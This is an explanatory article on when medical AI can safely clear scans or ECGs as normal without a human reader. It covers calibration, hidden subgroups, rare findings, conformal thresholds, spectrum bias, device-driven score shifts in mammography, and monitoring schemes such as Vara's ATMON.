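A selective model's coverage is the share of cases it answers, and its selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. For a normal-only boundary, coverage is the share of cases the AI clears, and selective risk is the false omission rate.

Requiring a model to be more confident before it answers usually lowers both the share of cases it answers and its error rate on them. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) tested this on a network that sorts small photographs into ten categories. It mislabelled 6.5% of the photographs when it had to answer every time, but only 0.9% of those it answered when it could skip the 21% it was least sure about. The improvement can be smaller with medical images. *Synthetic CT as a First Safeguard for Choosing Medical VLMs* (2026) tested whether models that read both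 images and text could tell if a scan showed a lung nodule. Discarding the less reliable half of the answers cut the error rate only from 40% to 25%.

Someone still has to choose the threshold. *Leveraging Uncertainty in Deep Learning for Selective Classification* (2019) credits the first solution to Chow, whose rule compares the expected cost of answering with the cost of passing the case on. Suppose the chance that a film shows disease is p, a missed case does harm M, and a radiologist's reading costs R. Clearing the film has an expected cost of p × M, so the AI should clear it only if

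p < R / M

If a missed case is 500 times as bad as one extra reading, the AI should clear films with a risk below 1 in 500. But this rule works only if the AI's risk estimate is a true probability.

### What good calibration can hide

If a model is well calibrated, 2 in every 1,000 films with a stated risk of 0.2% show disease. LaRocco and colleagues point out that neural networks are often poorly calibrated and that large language models tend to be overconfident. A model can also be well calibrated overall and still be badly wrong about a small group.

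Suppose an AI gives each of 5,000 chest X-rays a 0.2% risk of disease, and 10 of them turn out to show disease, so its estimates are perfectly calibrated overall. But 50 of the patients had a lung biopsy that morning, which can make a lung collapse, and 5 of the 10 X-rays showing disease are theirs. Their true risk was 10%, fifty times the AI's estimate, while everyone else's was about 0.1%, half the AI's estimate, and the two errors cancel out in the average.

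Averages can hide a rare disease in the same way. The invented AI from earlier clears 5,710 of 10,000 films, including 10 of the 500 that show disease. Suppose everyone had counted 2 of the other cleared films as healthy, but they show a finding that occurs in 1 film in 5,000, and the AI always calls this finding normal.

| | Without the rare finding | With the rare finding |
|---|---:|---:|
| Missed cases | 10 | 12 |
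| NPV | 99.82% | 99.79% |
| Sensitivity for all disease | 98.0% | 97.6% |
| Sensitivity for the rare finding | not measured | 0% |

The rare finding adds only 2 missed cases per 10,000 people tested, a change few hospitals would notice in either average. But a hospital that ran 100,000 films a year through this AI would give a normal report to all 20 people with the finding, unless something else on the film looked abnormal.

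Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) saw something similar in real data. In *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?*, they trained several versions of a small research model on VinDr, a collection of chest X-rays from Vietnam. The best-calibrated version's probabilities were off by about one percentage point on average, but at its usual thresholds it missed two-thirds of the rare findings. The two-thirds figure is a rough estimate, because the 1,500 test films contained only 56 examples of the five rarest findings.

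### Diseases hidden inside a label

Many labels cover several conditions. "Lung cancer", for example, includes solid and faint tumours, and software may do well on one kind and badly on the other. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues call this hidden stratification. They studied a hip fracture detector that caught 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones.

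The most worrying example was a model for detecting collapsed lungs. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, a tube that is easy to see on an X-ray, and 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test already had one. The model scored an X-ray of a collapsed lung with a drain higher than an X-ray without a collapsed lung 94% of the time. For collapsed lungs without a drain, the figure was 77%, compared with 50% for guessing. The model had apparently learned to look partly for the tube, so it did worse on patients nobody had treated yet.

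That model is old, and current products are presumably better at finding collapsed lungs. But the same problem could affect any product whose developers report one sensitivity for a mixed group. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues add that serious diseases tend to be rarer than mild ones, so the cases that matter least can dominate the average.

Rare findings are not always the hardest, though. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) tested three kinds of network on a public collection of chest X-rays covering 14 findings. The networks ranked the five rarest findings correctly 81% to 83% of the time, but the four most common only 73% to 76% of the time. The rare findings tended to look distinctive, while the most common, a vague shadowing called infiltration, was the hardest. On a second collection, the networks did worse on the rare findings. So a hospital can't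 identify the AI's weaknesses by listing rare diseases, and has to test the AI on each disease it worries about.

If software does not recognise a disease, a better confidence score will not help. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *One Score, Two Decisions*, asked language models to diagnose patients with rare diseases from lists of symptoms. Eight small models put the right disease first for at most 4.6% of the patients with the rarest diseases. If such a model answers for only 10% of those patients, it can be right at most 46% of the time (4.6 divided by 10), even if its confidence score picks out every correct answer. The stated confidence was also far too high for these diseases. Larger models got 16% to 22% of the rarest cases right, so a good confidence score could help them.

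The equivalent for X-rays is a disease whose films get the same scores as those of healthy patients. A hospital would then have to refer half of its healthy patients in order to refer half of the patients with that disease.

### Which patients get a false "normal"

AI can also miss more disease in some groups of patients than in others. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained models on about 700,000 American chest X-rays to predict the label "no finding". In the Boston data, the models were more likely to give this label wrongly to sick patients who were female, Black, Hispanic, under 20 or insured through Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. Healthy people in the same groups got fewer false alarms, so the models were more likely to call these patients healthy,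 not just less accurate for them.

This may partly be because some groups have less disease. If a model has learned that young people are rarely ill, it will tend to give them lower scores, so a single threshold will clear a larger share of ill young people than of ill older people.

A group's NPV can hide how many of its sick people the AI misses. Suppose 20 of 1,000 young patients are sick, and the AI clears 5 of them and 784 healthy ones. Suppose also that 400 of 1,000 old patients are sick, and the AI clears 40 of them and 300 healthy ones. The NPV is higher for the young, because the AI is wrong about 0.6% of the young people it clears and 12% of the old. But it misses a quarter of the sick young people and only a tenth of the sick old people. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found the same kind of reversal in their data, where a "no finding" verdict was more often correct for women and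 younger people.

The pattern also changed from place to place. In images from a research hospital near Washington, the models missed more disease in men and in people over 80, although the samples were small. Software extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, so labeling errors may explain some of the differences.

In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested CheXzero, a model that learned from X-rays paired with their reports instead of from disease labels. On 666 X-rays from Stanford, it was about as accurate as three radiologists, but its rate of missed disease varied more between demographic groups than theirs did. On Spanish X-rays, the gap between women and men exceeded 5 percentage points for 31 of 48 findings. This study and the Boston one used thresholds that balance misses against false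 alarms. A threshold chosen for clearing X-rays as normal would be more cautious and would probably narrow the gaps.

But extra caution may not help everyone equally. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) gradually raised the confidence that five models needed before they answered. Average accuracy rose every time. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, answering only half the questions raised accuracy from 77% to 95% in the second-worst group but only from 65% to 75% in the worst. When the task was to identify hair colour in photographs, the worst group's accuracy fell. For detecting fluid around the lung on chest X-rays, the result for the worst group was mixed.

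Letting a model answer only when its confidence is high lowers its accuracy if its high-confidence answers are wrong more often than its low-confidence ones. Suppose that in a group of 100 cases, the model gets 40 right with high confidence, 30 right with low confidence and 30 wrong with high confidence, for an accuracy of 70%. If it answers only the 70 high-confidence cases, it gets 40 right, and its accuracy falls to 57%.

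A normal-only boundary partly protects against this, because lowering its threshold never clears an additional sick patient. The remaining misses can still be concentrated in one group. Jones and colleagues got better results from models trained to be equally accurate for all groups before any abstention, but the developers had to know which group each training case belonged to.

### "Normal" electrocardiograms during heart attacks

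An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity, and many machines print an interpretation of it. The American Heart Association recommends that a clinician check the ECG of every adult with chest pain within 10 minutes. These checks constantly interrupt clinicians, so some researchers have proposed that ECGs the machine labels normal could wait until a doctor sees the patient.

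*Validity of Computer-interpreted "Normal" and "Otherwise Normal" ECG* (Deutsch, Poroksy and colleagues, 2023) supports this. Cardiologists found no STEMI, the kind of heart attack that raises one part of the ECG trace, in 2,275 ECGs that a rule-based program had called "normal" or "otherwise normal" at a Massachusetts hospital. The researchers did not follow the patients after they left the hospital, or look for blocked heart arteries that don't produce the STEMI pattern but can need equally urgent treatment.

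McLaren's *Four patients with chest pain and 'normal' ECG* describes a study that started with heart attack patients instead. Of 394 patients whom a hospital had treated as STEMI emergencies and who had a blocked or badly narrowed artery, 16 (4.1%) had a first ECG that the computer labelled normal. Emergency doctors spotted 6 of the 16 straight away, and those patients reached the treatment room in an average of 80 minutes, compared with 238 minutes for the other 10.

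Both results can be true. At the Massachusetts hospital, the program called about 40% of ECGs normal, so 2,275 normal results imply roughly 5,700 patients in total. If 1 in 200 of them had this kind of heart attack, that makes about 28 patients, and at McLaren's rate the program would have called about one of their ECGs normal on average. The chance that it would call none of them normal is about 31%.

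Those programs follow fixed rules. Queen of Hearts is a newer neural network that looks for blocked arteries, including those in people whose ECGs don't meet the STEMI criteria. In *Improved Detection of Acute Coronary Occlusion Myocardial Infarction* (2026), Lindow, Nyström and colleagues ran it on the ECGs of 24,511 people with chest pain at five Swedish emergency departments, 467 of whom had a heart attack from a blocked artery. It caught 52% of these heart attacks, compared with 23% for the STEMI criteria. The software gives a score from 0 to 1, and the table shows its results at the usual threshold of 0.5 and at a much more cautious one.

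| | Heart attacks missed | People at or below the threshold | Missed per 10,000 of them |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Threshold 0.5 | 224 | 24,031 | 93 |
| Threshold 0.05 | 167 | 23,393 | 71 |
| Clearing everyone | 467 | 24,511 | 191 |

Lowering the threshold to a tenth of its usual value would catch only 57 of the 224 missed heart attacks. The other 167, or 36% of all the heart attacks, had scores of 0.05 or less. Only 0.7% of the people with scores that low had a blocked artery, so the scores were not too optimistic on average. This group included so many of the heart attacks because it was so large.

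The test was hard because ambulance crews had already taken patients with obvious STEMIs straight to specialists, and an artery that was blocked later may have been open during the first ECG. Queen of Hearts is designed to flag heart attacks, and nobody in the study used it to send people home. Doctors also had blood tests. Still, the result shows that a very low score from a modern model can't rule out this kind of heart attack by itself.

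The same scores would be riskier among sicker patients. *Detecting Occlusion Myocardial Infarction with an AI-Powered ECG Model* describes 363 ECGs that did not meet the STEMI criteria but came from patients with a suspected blocked artery. About a fifth had one. At its strictest alarm setting, the AI missed 25 of the 74 blocked arteries, and its NPV was 91.5%.

### Can other checks catch the rare cases?

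Some developers add a detector for unfamiliar inputs, which measures how far an image's features are from those of the training images and sends distant ones to a person whatever their score. *AT-CXR* (2025) combines this measure with the model's confidence to decide which chest X-rays need more checks. Such a detector should catch a child's X-ray or a badly rotated film. According to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026), these detectors find obvious outliers but do poorly on subtle differences in how an image was taken. They will probably do poorly on subtle disease too, because a film with a thin sliver of air beside the lung looks like a healthy film almost everywhere.

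Unfamiliar diseases are a separate problem. The software that Schalekamp and colleagues studied scores ten abnormalities, so a disease outside those ten has no score of its own. Jiang and colleagues examined the general version of this problem by removing the right answer from some lists of candidates. The gap between the top two candidates had been a good guide to whether the top one was right, but in one of their tests it was the worst of three guides to whether the list contained the right answer. Software that chooses well among known diseases may therefore need a different signal to detect an unfamiliar one.

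Developers can also search for hidden groups before the software goes live. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had a program sort the X-rays of collapsed lungs into clusters of similar images. A chest drain appeared in only 17% of the images in the cluster with the most errors and 84% of those in the cluster with the fewest, so a radiologist comparing the two would probably have spotted the problem. The same method found nothing useful in X-rays of arms and legs. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) explains that checking age, sex and hospital isn't enough because the groups in which AI fails do not always match the information that hospitals record.

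A second model helps if its mistakes differ from the first one's. In *Artificial Intelligence Detection of Occlusive Myocardial Infarction from Electrocardiograms Interpreted as "Normal"*, Karim, Helseth and colleagues (2025) tested the AI model Queen of Hearts on 37 first ECGs that older programs had called normal, all from patients with heart attacks. It called 31 of them abnormal. But the cases came mostly from a teaching blog, and an expert had already recognised the heart attack on at least one of each patient's ECGs, so the model would probably do worse on ordinary misses. The study also included no healthy patients, so it can't show how many false alarms a second model would add.

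Models often fail on the same cases. In *Synthetic CT as a First Safeguard for Choosing Medical VLMs*, four models all missed the lung nodule in 50.5% of cases, compared with the 38.4% expected if their errors were independent. No vote among the four could have found those nodules. In Moscow, a second product caught nearly a third of the first one's misses, which is useful but far fewer than it would have caught if their errors were independent.

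Setting a separate threshold for each finding works better for some diseases than for others. Pham and colleagues lowered one version of their model's thresholds for rare findings, without otherwise changing it, as long as at least 10% or 5% of the alerts in a set of practice films were correct. They did this on the Vietnamese films and on nearly 79,000 films from Boston.

| | Vietnam: rare findings missed | Vietnam: alerts per 100 films | Boston: rare findings missed | Boston: alerts per 100 films |
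|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Usual thresholds | 47% | 4.9 | 87% | 6.4 |
| At least 10% of alerts correct | 31% | 18.2 | 81% | 7.1 |
| At least 5% of alerts correct | 27% | 38.9 | 74% | 19.3 |

In Boston, the lowest thresholds tripled the alerts and still missed three-quarters of the rare findings. The Vietnamese results were better but uneven. The miss rate fell from 90% to 16% for calcifications but hardly changed for collapsed lungs, of which there were only seven. A film with a missed rare finding might still reach a radiologist because of something else on it, so a boundary would clear fewer of these films than the table suggests.

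### What a conformal guarantee covers

Conformal methods use a hospital's own cases to choose a threshold, and they come with a mathematical limit on the miss rate. The hospital collects n films that show disease, runs the AI on them and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. If it wants to miss at most a share α of diseased films, it calculates

k = α × (n + 1), rounded down

and uses the k-th lowest score as the threshold. With 999 diseased films and a limit of 1%, k is 10. The AI then clears only films that score below the tenth-lowest diseased film.

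If the next diseased film comes from the same population as the other 999, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. The AI clears it only if it lands in one of the lowest 10 places, a chance of 10 in 1,000, or 1%. This holds no matter how bad the AI is, although a bad AI will clear few healthy people at that threshold.

The guarantee assumes that new and old cases are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would make no difference. A new scanner or a different group of patients can violate this assumption.

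Even if the assumption holds, 1% is an average over all the samples a hospital might have drawn. If many hospitals followed this procedure, each with its own 999 films, about 7% would have a true miss rate above 1.5%.

The 1% limit is also an average over diseases. In the example with 10,000 films, the finding that occurs once in 5,000 accounts for 2 of the 502 diseased films, or about 4 in 1,000. The limit allows 10 misses per 1,000 diseased films, so the AI can miss the rare finding every time and still meet the limit.

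A hospital could apply the recipe to each disease separately and use the strictest threshold. But if the limit is 1% and a disease has fewer than 99 examples, k is zero and the AI isn't allowed to clear any films. If a finding occurs once in 5,000 films, the hospital would have to search about 500,000 films to collect 99 examples. It can't collect examples of a disease that nobody has thought of.

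Geifman and El-Yaniv's method gives a related guarantee by searching for a threshold that keeps the error rate among answered cases below a target, with a chosen probability such as 99.9%. For a normal-only boundary, this limits only the false omission rate, so it doesn't protect people with a rare disease either.

### Weighing misses by harm

Like NPV, most of these measures count a missed healed fracture as heavily as a missed pneumonia. A better measure would weight each miss by how much worse off the patient is because of it, so a missed old scar would count for nothing. The harm depends on how dangerous the disease is and on whether treatment would have helped. A missed collapsed lung does great harm because doctors could have treated it that day.

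Chow's rule extends to several findings. The AI multiplies the probability of each finding by the harm of missing it, adds up the results, and clears the film only if the total is less than the cost of a reading. If a reading costs 1 unit, the AI clears a film with a 10% chance of an old scar (harm 0.1 if missed), because the expected harm is 0.01. It refers a film with a 0.5% chance of a collapsed lung (harm 1,000 if missed), because the expected harm is 5. A boundary based only on the probability of the most likely finding would rank the first film as more worrying.

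Weighting missed findings can also reverse a comparison between products. In this invented example, a missed scar counts as 1, a missed nodule as 10 and a missed collapsed lung as 100.

| | Scars missed | Nodules missed | Collapsed lungs missed | All misses | Weighted harm |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Product A | 40 | 5 | 0 | 45 | 90 |
| Product B | 5 | 5 | 3 | 13 | 355 |

Product B has less than a third as many misses and does about four times the harm.

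A hospital can often choose between products without knowing the exact weights. Product A is the better choice here as long as one missed collapsed lung is at least 12 times as bad as one missed scar, and few doctors would dispute that. Exact weights can be hard to set. Geifman and El-Yaniv avoid them for this reason, and give the example of trying to quantify how bad it is for an autopilot to switch itself off.

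Measuring severity may be harder than agreeing on weights. *Cross-modal triage network* (2026) describes software that grades how urgent a chest X-ray is. On 100 films, it agreed well with grades that a language program had extracted from the written reports, scoring 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Its agreement with a radiologist who graded the same films without seeing its answers was only 0.14. It rated 29 films as less urgent than the radiologist did and 39 as more urgent. The two agreed on only 32, though the paper calls the pattern reassuring because most disagreements were by a single grade. If a hospital wants to weight misses by harm, radiologists should grade them without knowing whether the AI or a person made the mistake, as in the 2024 Danish study.

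## Why can a boundary that held in one place fail in another?

A hospital has to judge a normal-only boundary by results from other hospitals or from its own past patients. Those results can stop applying if disease is more or less common among the new patients, or if their cases are easier or harder to recognise.

If only the prevalence changes, the software's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, so a hospital that knows its own prevalence can calculate the new negative predictive value (NPV). Sensitivity and specificity do change when the kind of case changes, and the old results may not show by how much.

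### When early disease replaces advanced disease

Suppose an AI clears 60% of healthy people, 1% of people with a large lung tumour and 20% of people with a small one. In the table, "mostly large" means 90% of the tumours are large, as they might be in a hospital. "Mostly small" means 70% are small, as they might be in a screening programme.

| People with a tumour | Tumours | Share of tumours missed | Missed per 10,000 cleared | NPV |
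|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | Mostly large | 2.9% | 53 | 99.5% |
| 10% | Mostly small | 14.3% | 258 | 97.4% |
| 1% | Mostly large | 2.9% | 5 | 99.95% |
| 1% | Mostly small | 14.3% | 24 | 99.8% |

Both changes usually happen at once when a tool moves from a hospital to a screening programme. In this example, the tool would seem safer because its NPV would rise from 99.5% to 99.8%, but the share of tumours it missed would rise fivefold. A programme that corrected only for prevalence would expect 5 missed tumours per 10,000 cleared cases but would get 24.

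This is spectrum bias, the error of measuring a test on a different mix of patients from the mix it will meet in use. Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978) identified it as one reason many tests had proved worthless after an optimistic start, in *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*. One of their examples was a blood test for carcinoembryonic antigen (CEA), a protein that some bowel cancers release. The test's sensitivity is low for early colon cancer and rises with the stage of the disease (CancerNetwork). According to FPnotebook, a reference site for doctors, CEA is high in under 25% of patients at the two earliest stages, 50% at the next stage and 75% at the most advanced.

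At those rates, the blood test would have a sensitivity of just over 60% in a study of 100 patients with 60 at the most advanced stage, 30 at the stage before it and 10 at the early stages. If those numbers were 10, 20 and 70 instead, its sensitivity would be at most 35%.

*Sensitivity and specificity do vary with disease prevalence*, by Leeflang, Bossuyt and Irwig, separates real reasons for differences in a test's accuracy from artefacts. For example, family doctors tend to refer patients with obvious symptoms, so hospitals see more advanced disease, which is a real reason. An artefact can arise when the reference standard is sometimes wrong, because the effect of its mistakes on the measured accuracy depends on how many patients are ill.

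Leeflang's group then looked for the pattern in 23 meta-analyses, each combining many studies of one test. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) report in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* that accuracy varied with prevalence in about one in three of them. Specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each extra percentage point of prevalence. In the studies of CT scans for blood clots in the lung, estimated sensitivity was 69% where a quarter of the patients had a clot and 98% where four-fifths did.

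Sensitivity followed no general pattern across the 23, but in a later collection of 6,909 studies it tended to be higher where disease was more common. A difference in prevalence is a warning sign that the patients differ in other ways too, though prevalence itself probably doesn't cause these differences in sensitivity. A hospital whose prevalence is far from a study's should therefore doubt that study's sensitivity as well as its NPV.

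### Tests on clear disease and clear health

Most diseases range from barely present to obvious, and most errors happen near the dividing line. Usher-Smith and colleagues give the example of a pregnancy test that researchers try at an antenatal clinic. The women there are either definitely pregnant or friends and relatives who almost certainly aren't, so the test looks more accurate than it would among women in the first weeks of pregnancy.

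Researchers get a similar sample when they recruit sick people from one place and healthy people from another. UCSF's *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, a teaching text, says that such studies tend to include people whose condition is more clear-cut than is usual in practice.

Usher-Smith and colleagues illustrate the effect with an invented test for bacterial infection. In a study of 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic and 60 patients from an orthopaedic clinic, its sensitivity and specificity are both 97%. In the general population, where 10% are infected, they are 72% and 92%. If a family doctor used the test to send people home, the study's figures would predict 34 missed infections per 10,000 people cleared, but the general population's figures would predict 327.

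This error particularly affects a boundary, because the sick people it clears are mostly the borderline cases that such a study leaves out. Testing on very healthy volunteers also overstates how much work the AI would save. An AI may easily clear a 25-year-old with spotless lungs, but many healthy patients in a real clinic have old scars or a slightly enlarged heart.

Excluding awkward cases limits what a study can show in the same way. The 2026 evaluation of Google's mammography AI, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, excluded women with breast implants, women under special screening because of high risk, poor-quality images and examinations without exactly the four standard views. Its results cover 115,973 of the 125,000 women originally selected and, in the later test on current patients, 9,266 of 10,878 cases (85%).

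These exclusions are reasonable if the software applies the same ones in practice and passes every excluded case to a person. The hospital then saves less work than the study suggests, but the excluded women are no worse off. If someone later relaxes the exclusions to save more work, the safety results no longer apply.

The Royal College of Radiologists describes an invented case in which staff misunderstand such a limit. A hospital uses an adults-only AI tool to move abnormal head scans to the top of the reading list. A radiographer notices bleeding on a child's scan but says nothing, assuming the AI will flag it, and the child's report is hours late. If the AI were allowed to act alone on scans it judged normal, a failed age check could be worse, because the AI might clear the scan. The Royal College also reports that in 2022 the American College of Radiology warned of a real AI tool that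 had failed to detect bleeding in a child's head.

### When the machines change

A boundary can also fail because of distribution shift, a change in patients, equipment or practice that makes live cases differ from those in the tests. This can happen even if the patients stay the same. Google's study is a good example because the same research team saw both the old results and the live ones. The AI was one of two readers and did not clear anyone alone, but it also depended on a threshold.

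On mammograms mostly from 2015 and 2016, the AI found more cancers than the first human reader, with slightly more false alarms. But its recall rate differed between X-ray machines, which was an early sign of trouble. It would have recalled 6.3% of women X-rayed on an older machine, the Lorad Selenia, and 10.9% of those X-rayed on a newer one from the same manufacturer, the Selenia Dimensions.

The team then ran the AI on current patients at 12 London sites in late 2023 and early 2024, without letting it affect anyone's care. With the initial thresholds, which the team had set using the old images, the AI would have recalled 11.3% of the women at one screening service, compared with 3.8% for the first human reader. At the other service, the figures were 12.3% and 5.3%.

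On a comparable definition of cancer, the AI ranked a breast with cancer above a healthy one about 98% of the time in both periods, so it had not become worse at telling them apart. But a given score no longer meant the same thing as it had on the old images. The researchers attribute this change to the eight years between the two sets of images, during which clinics bought new machines, human readers became more selective and the mix of cases changed.

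In Aberdeen, a routine software upgrade was enough to make a boundary fail. A research team ran Mia, an AI system from the company Kheiron, on 55,916 mammograms taken there between 2016 and 2019. At its standard threshold, Mia would have recalled 48% of the women, compared with the 5% the clinic recalled. Nobody had evaluated Mia on the model of machine that Aberdeen used, although Sharma and Ng (2023), in a study with Kheiron, had concluded that AI could work across different equipment and countries.

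After Kheiron had reset the threshold with local images, the researchers noticed that recalls jumped on four machines on different dates. The image files showed that each jump followed an upgrade to the machine's own software. The AI's monthly recall rate had been 8% to 13% before the upgrades and was 24% to 39% after them, while the first human reader's rate hardly changed. (The Royal College's account of what seems to be the same episode gives nearly half as the rate after the upgrade, but that was the rate at the original threshold.)

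In London and Aberdeen, scores shifted upwards, which is the safer direction. The AI then clears fewer people, which wastes radiologists' time but doesn't add missed cases. A shift towards lower scores is dangerous, and Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) found one in Switzerland (*AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*).

One study tested a commercial AI on 22,673 mammograms from three models of machine, using the same threshold for all three. That threshold was for recalling women, and a boundary for letting the AI act alone would use a more cautious one.

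| Machine | Median score, out of 100 | Share below the threshold | Cancers found at screening that scored below it |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Siemens | 10 | 76.5% | 2 of 62 |
| GE | 8 | 77.3% | 2 of 20 |
| Philips | 3 | 95.0% | 12 of 33 |

Differences between the women don't explain the gap, because scores on the Philips machine were still about 10 points lower on average after adjustment for age, breast density and several other factors. Blum and colleagues suspect that the AI was trained on too few images from that machine. The supplier had licensed the software for all three machines, and the people running the programme did not know about the difference beforehand.

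If the threshold had been used as the boundary for letting the AI act alone, the AI would have cleared more than a third of the cancers that radiologists found on the Philips machine. The negative predictive value (NPV) for that machine would still have been about 99.8%, counting the same cancers.

### What a local threshold can repair

The usual remedy is to set a threshold for each type of machine using the hospital's own images, which must include enough sick patients. To set its first local threshold in Aberdeen, Kheiron received 16,204 examinations, including those of 200 women with confirmed cancer. So few cancers had turned up since the upgrades that the researchers had to supply 35 more.

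The new thresholds, one for each version of the machines' software, cut Mia's recall rate on the test images from 48% to 13%. But they raised the number of cancers it would have missed from 5 to 26, out of 303 found at screening. If the thresholds had been used as boundaries for letting the AI clear women alone, the original one would have cleared 23,515 women, with about 2 known cancers per 10,000 cleared, and the new ones 39,548, with nearly 7 per 10,000. So a hospital that adjusts the threshold until the AI clears the expected share of cases restores the saving in work but may make screening less safe.

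Google's team had to adjust the AI's thresholds by recall rate because it did not yet know which women had cancer. It aimed to keep the AI's recall rate within two percentage points of the first reader's. After two weeks the team changed the thresholds, and one service then met the target exactly. At the other, the AI still recalled 10% of women, more than five points above the first reader's rate.

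Changing the threshold cannot correct every shift. Blum and colleagues calculated the best separate threshold for each machine, and the AI still passed 8 of the 33 cancers on the Philips machine. They chose and tested these thresholds on the same images, so the results might be worse for new patients. A lower threshold would catch more cancers, but a quarter of those on the Philips machine scored 16 or less. Blum and colleagues conclude that a programme may have to stop using the AI on some machines.

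Another approach is to keep the machines unchanged. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports on GEMINI, a 2023 study of 10,889 women in Aberdeen. The team paused all changes to mammography hardware and software because earlier upgrades had caused trouble. Kheiron had recommended a fresh calibration before the study began, but the team lacked the time and the approvals, so it used thresholds based on the older local images. The AI would have recalled 14.6% of the women, compared with 13.0% in the earlier study.

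In GEMINI, two people read every mammogram, and senior readers rechecked any that the two had passed but the AI had flagged. These rechecks found 11 more cancers. In a simulation, the AI also replaced the second reader whenever it and the first reader agreed that a woman needed no recall. This would have cut reading by 37% without missing any cancer that routine reading had found.

A person still read every mammogram in that simulation, so it did not test a normal-only boundary. GEMINI also paused upgrades, which no clinic can do indefinitely, so it can't show how well the AI performs after them. The three-year count of interval cancers is not yet available.

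The AI also did not read 1,260 examinations, about a tenth of those it received, because they fell outside its intended use. De Vries and colleagues point out that the gains would look smaller if measured across all women screened. Another 4,992 examinations never reached the AI because old code ended the session after 30 minutes of inactivity. This did no harm because people were reading every examination anyway. In a service where the AI handled the easy cases alone, the same fault would suddenly give radiologists thousands of extra mammograms to read.

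### Monitoring a live boundary, step by step

Before the software clears anyone, the hospital runs it silently for several weeks and records the spread of scores and the share of cases below the threshold, separately for each machine. These figures become the baseline for monitoring.

Once the boundary is in use, the software should check whether the patient is eligible, whether the views are complete, and which machine and software version produced the image before it scores each image. If the version is unfamiliar, the software should send all cases from that machine to radiologists until the hospital has a new baseline. In Aberdeen, the version check alone would have caught each upgrade with the first image.

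The spread of scores and the share cleared come next, because both are available the same day. Suppose a site screens 200 women a day and the AI normally clears 60% of them. The number cleared will vary by chance from day to day, but it will nearly always fall between 100 and 140. If a fault raises the share cleared to 75%, or about 150 women, the site will probably notice on the first day. If it raises the share to 63%, or 126 women, the site will rarely notice from a single day's number but usually will from a month's total.

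The site has to watch each machine separately. If one machine takes a tenth of the images and the share of its images cleared jumps from 60% to 90%, the share for the whole site rises only from 60% to 63%. The site should also compare each month's share with the fixed baseline, not with the month before, or a rise of half a point a month will never set off an alarm.

The next signals are how many women radiologists recall and how many cancers they find. These relate more closely to harm but take longer to reveal a problem. Suppose the same site normally finds 6 cancers a week. If the AI starts to clear half of the cancers that radiologists used to find, the shortfall will be distinguishable from chance after about six weeks. If it clears an extra tenth of them, the shortfall will take nearly three years to detect.

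Google's live test shows how noisy such figures are. There were only 73 cancers among the 9,266 women, and recall rates varied a lot from week to week, for the human readers as well as the AI. Checking that the AI works equally well for different groups takes even more data. The researchers estimate needing 150 to 200 cancers found at screening in each group. At the rate in their live test, that means at least 19,000 women per group.

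The problem in London came to light because a human reader had judged the same women as the AI. A boundary also removes that comparison for the cases the AI clears alone. The Royal College of Radiologists suggests tracking how often the AI and people disagree, and investigating if, for example, the rate rises from 3% to 8%. This works only for cases referred to a person. For cases the AI clears, the hospital can only compare the AI's results with its past results and have people re-read a random sample.

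When a signal crosses its limit, the hospital should send every case to radiologists before looking for the cause. Radiologists then re-read the cases cleared since the fault began, starting with those from the affected machines. The AI resumes clearing cases only after another silent run.

### Vara's ATMON

Vara has built this kind of monitoring into a system called ATMON (Autonomous-Triage Monitoring). According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage*, ATMON sets each site's operating point, meaning the threshold and the resulting balance of misses and false alarms. Vara says ATMON also tracks system health, daily performance signals, cancer detection and recall rates, and changes in mammography hardware. If these move outside defined limits, ATMON returns the site to full reading by radiologists.

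Vara's chief executive, Jonas Muff, told MedTech Dive that even the best model's performance can shift outside a study and that "we need to notice when this happens". The evidence from London, Aberdeen and Switzerland supports his view. Automatic fallback seems better than an alert, which a busy manager could ignore.

The company is the only source for these descriptions. They do not give the limits, how long a signal must stay outside them, how often ATMON has returned a site to full reading, or whether it has ever failed to react to a real fault. A hospital would need this information for its safety case.

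Vara says the system draws on seven years of monitoring every case. But radiologists still read the mammograms it tagged as normal during those years, and in PRAIM they found 45 cancers among them. Once the system handles these mammograms alone, nobody will find such cancers at screening, and the company will lose one of its most useful signals of what the system misses.

The fallback also depends on having radiologists available. Vara says its software handles more than 250,000 screenings a month in Germany. If every site using it let it clear mammograms at the rate in PRAIM and one faulty update affected them all, radiologists would suddenly have about 140,000 more mammograms a month to read, most of them twice.

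### What the signals catch and what they miss

The times in this table are rough estimates for the invented site that screens 200 women a day.

| Change | Signal most likely to show it | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| New machine or software version | Record of equipment | Same day |
| Most scores fall sharply | Share cleared | A day or two |
| Scores fall slightly | Share cleared, over many cases | About a month |
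| AI clears half of the cancers | Detection rate | About six weeks |
| AI clears an extra tenth of the cancers | Detection rate | Nearly three years |
| AI has always scored a rare cancer as normal | None of these | Never |

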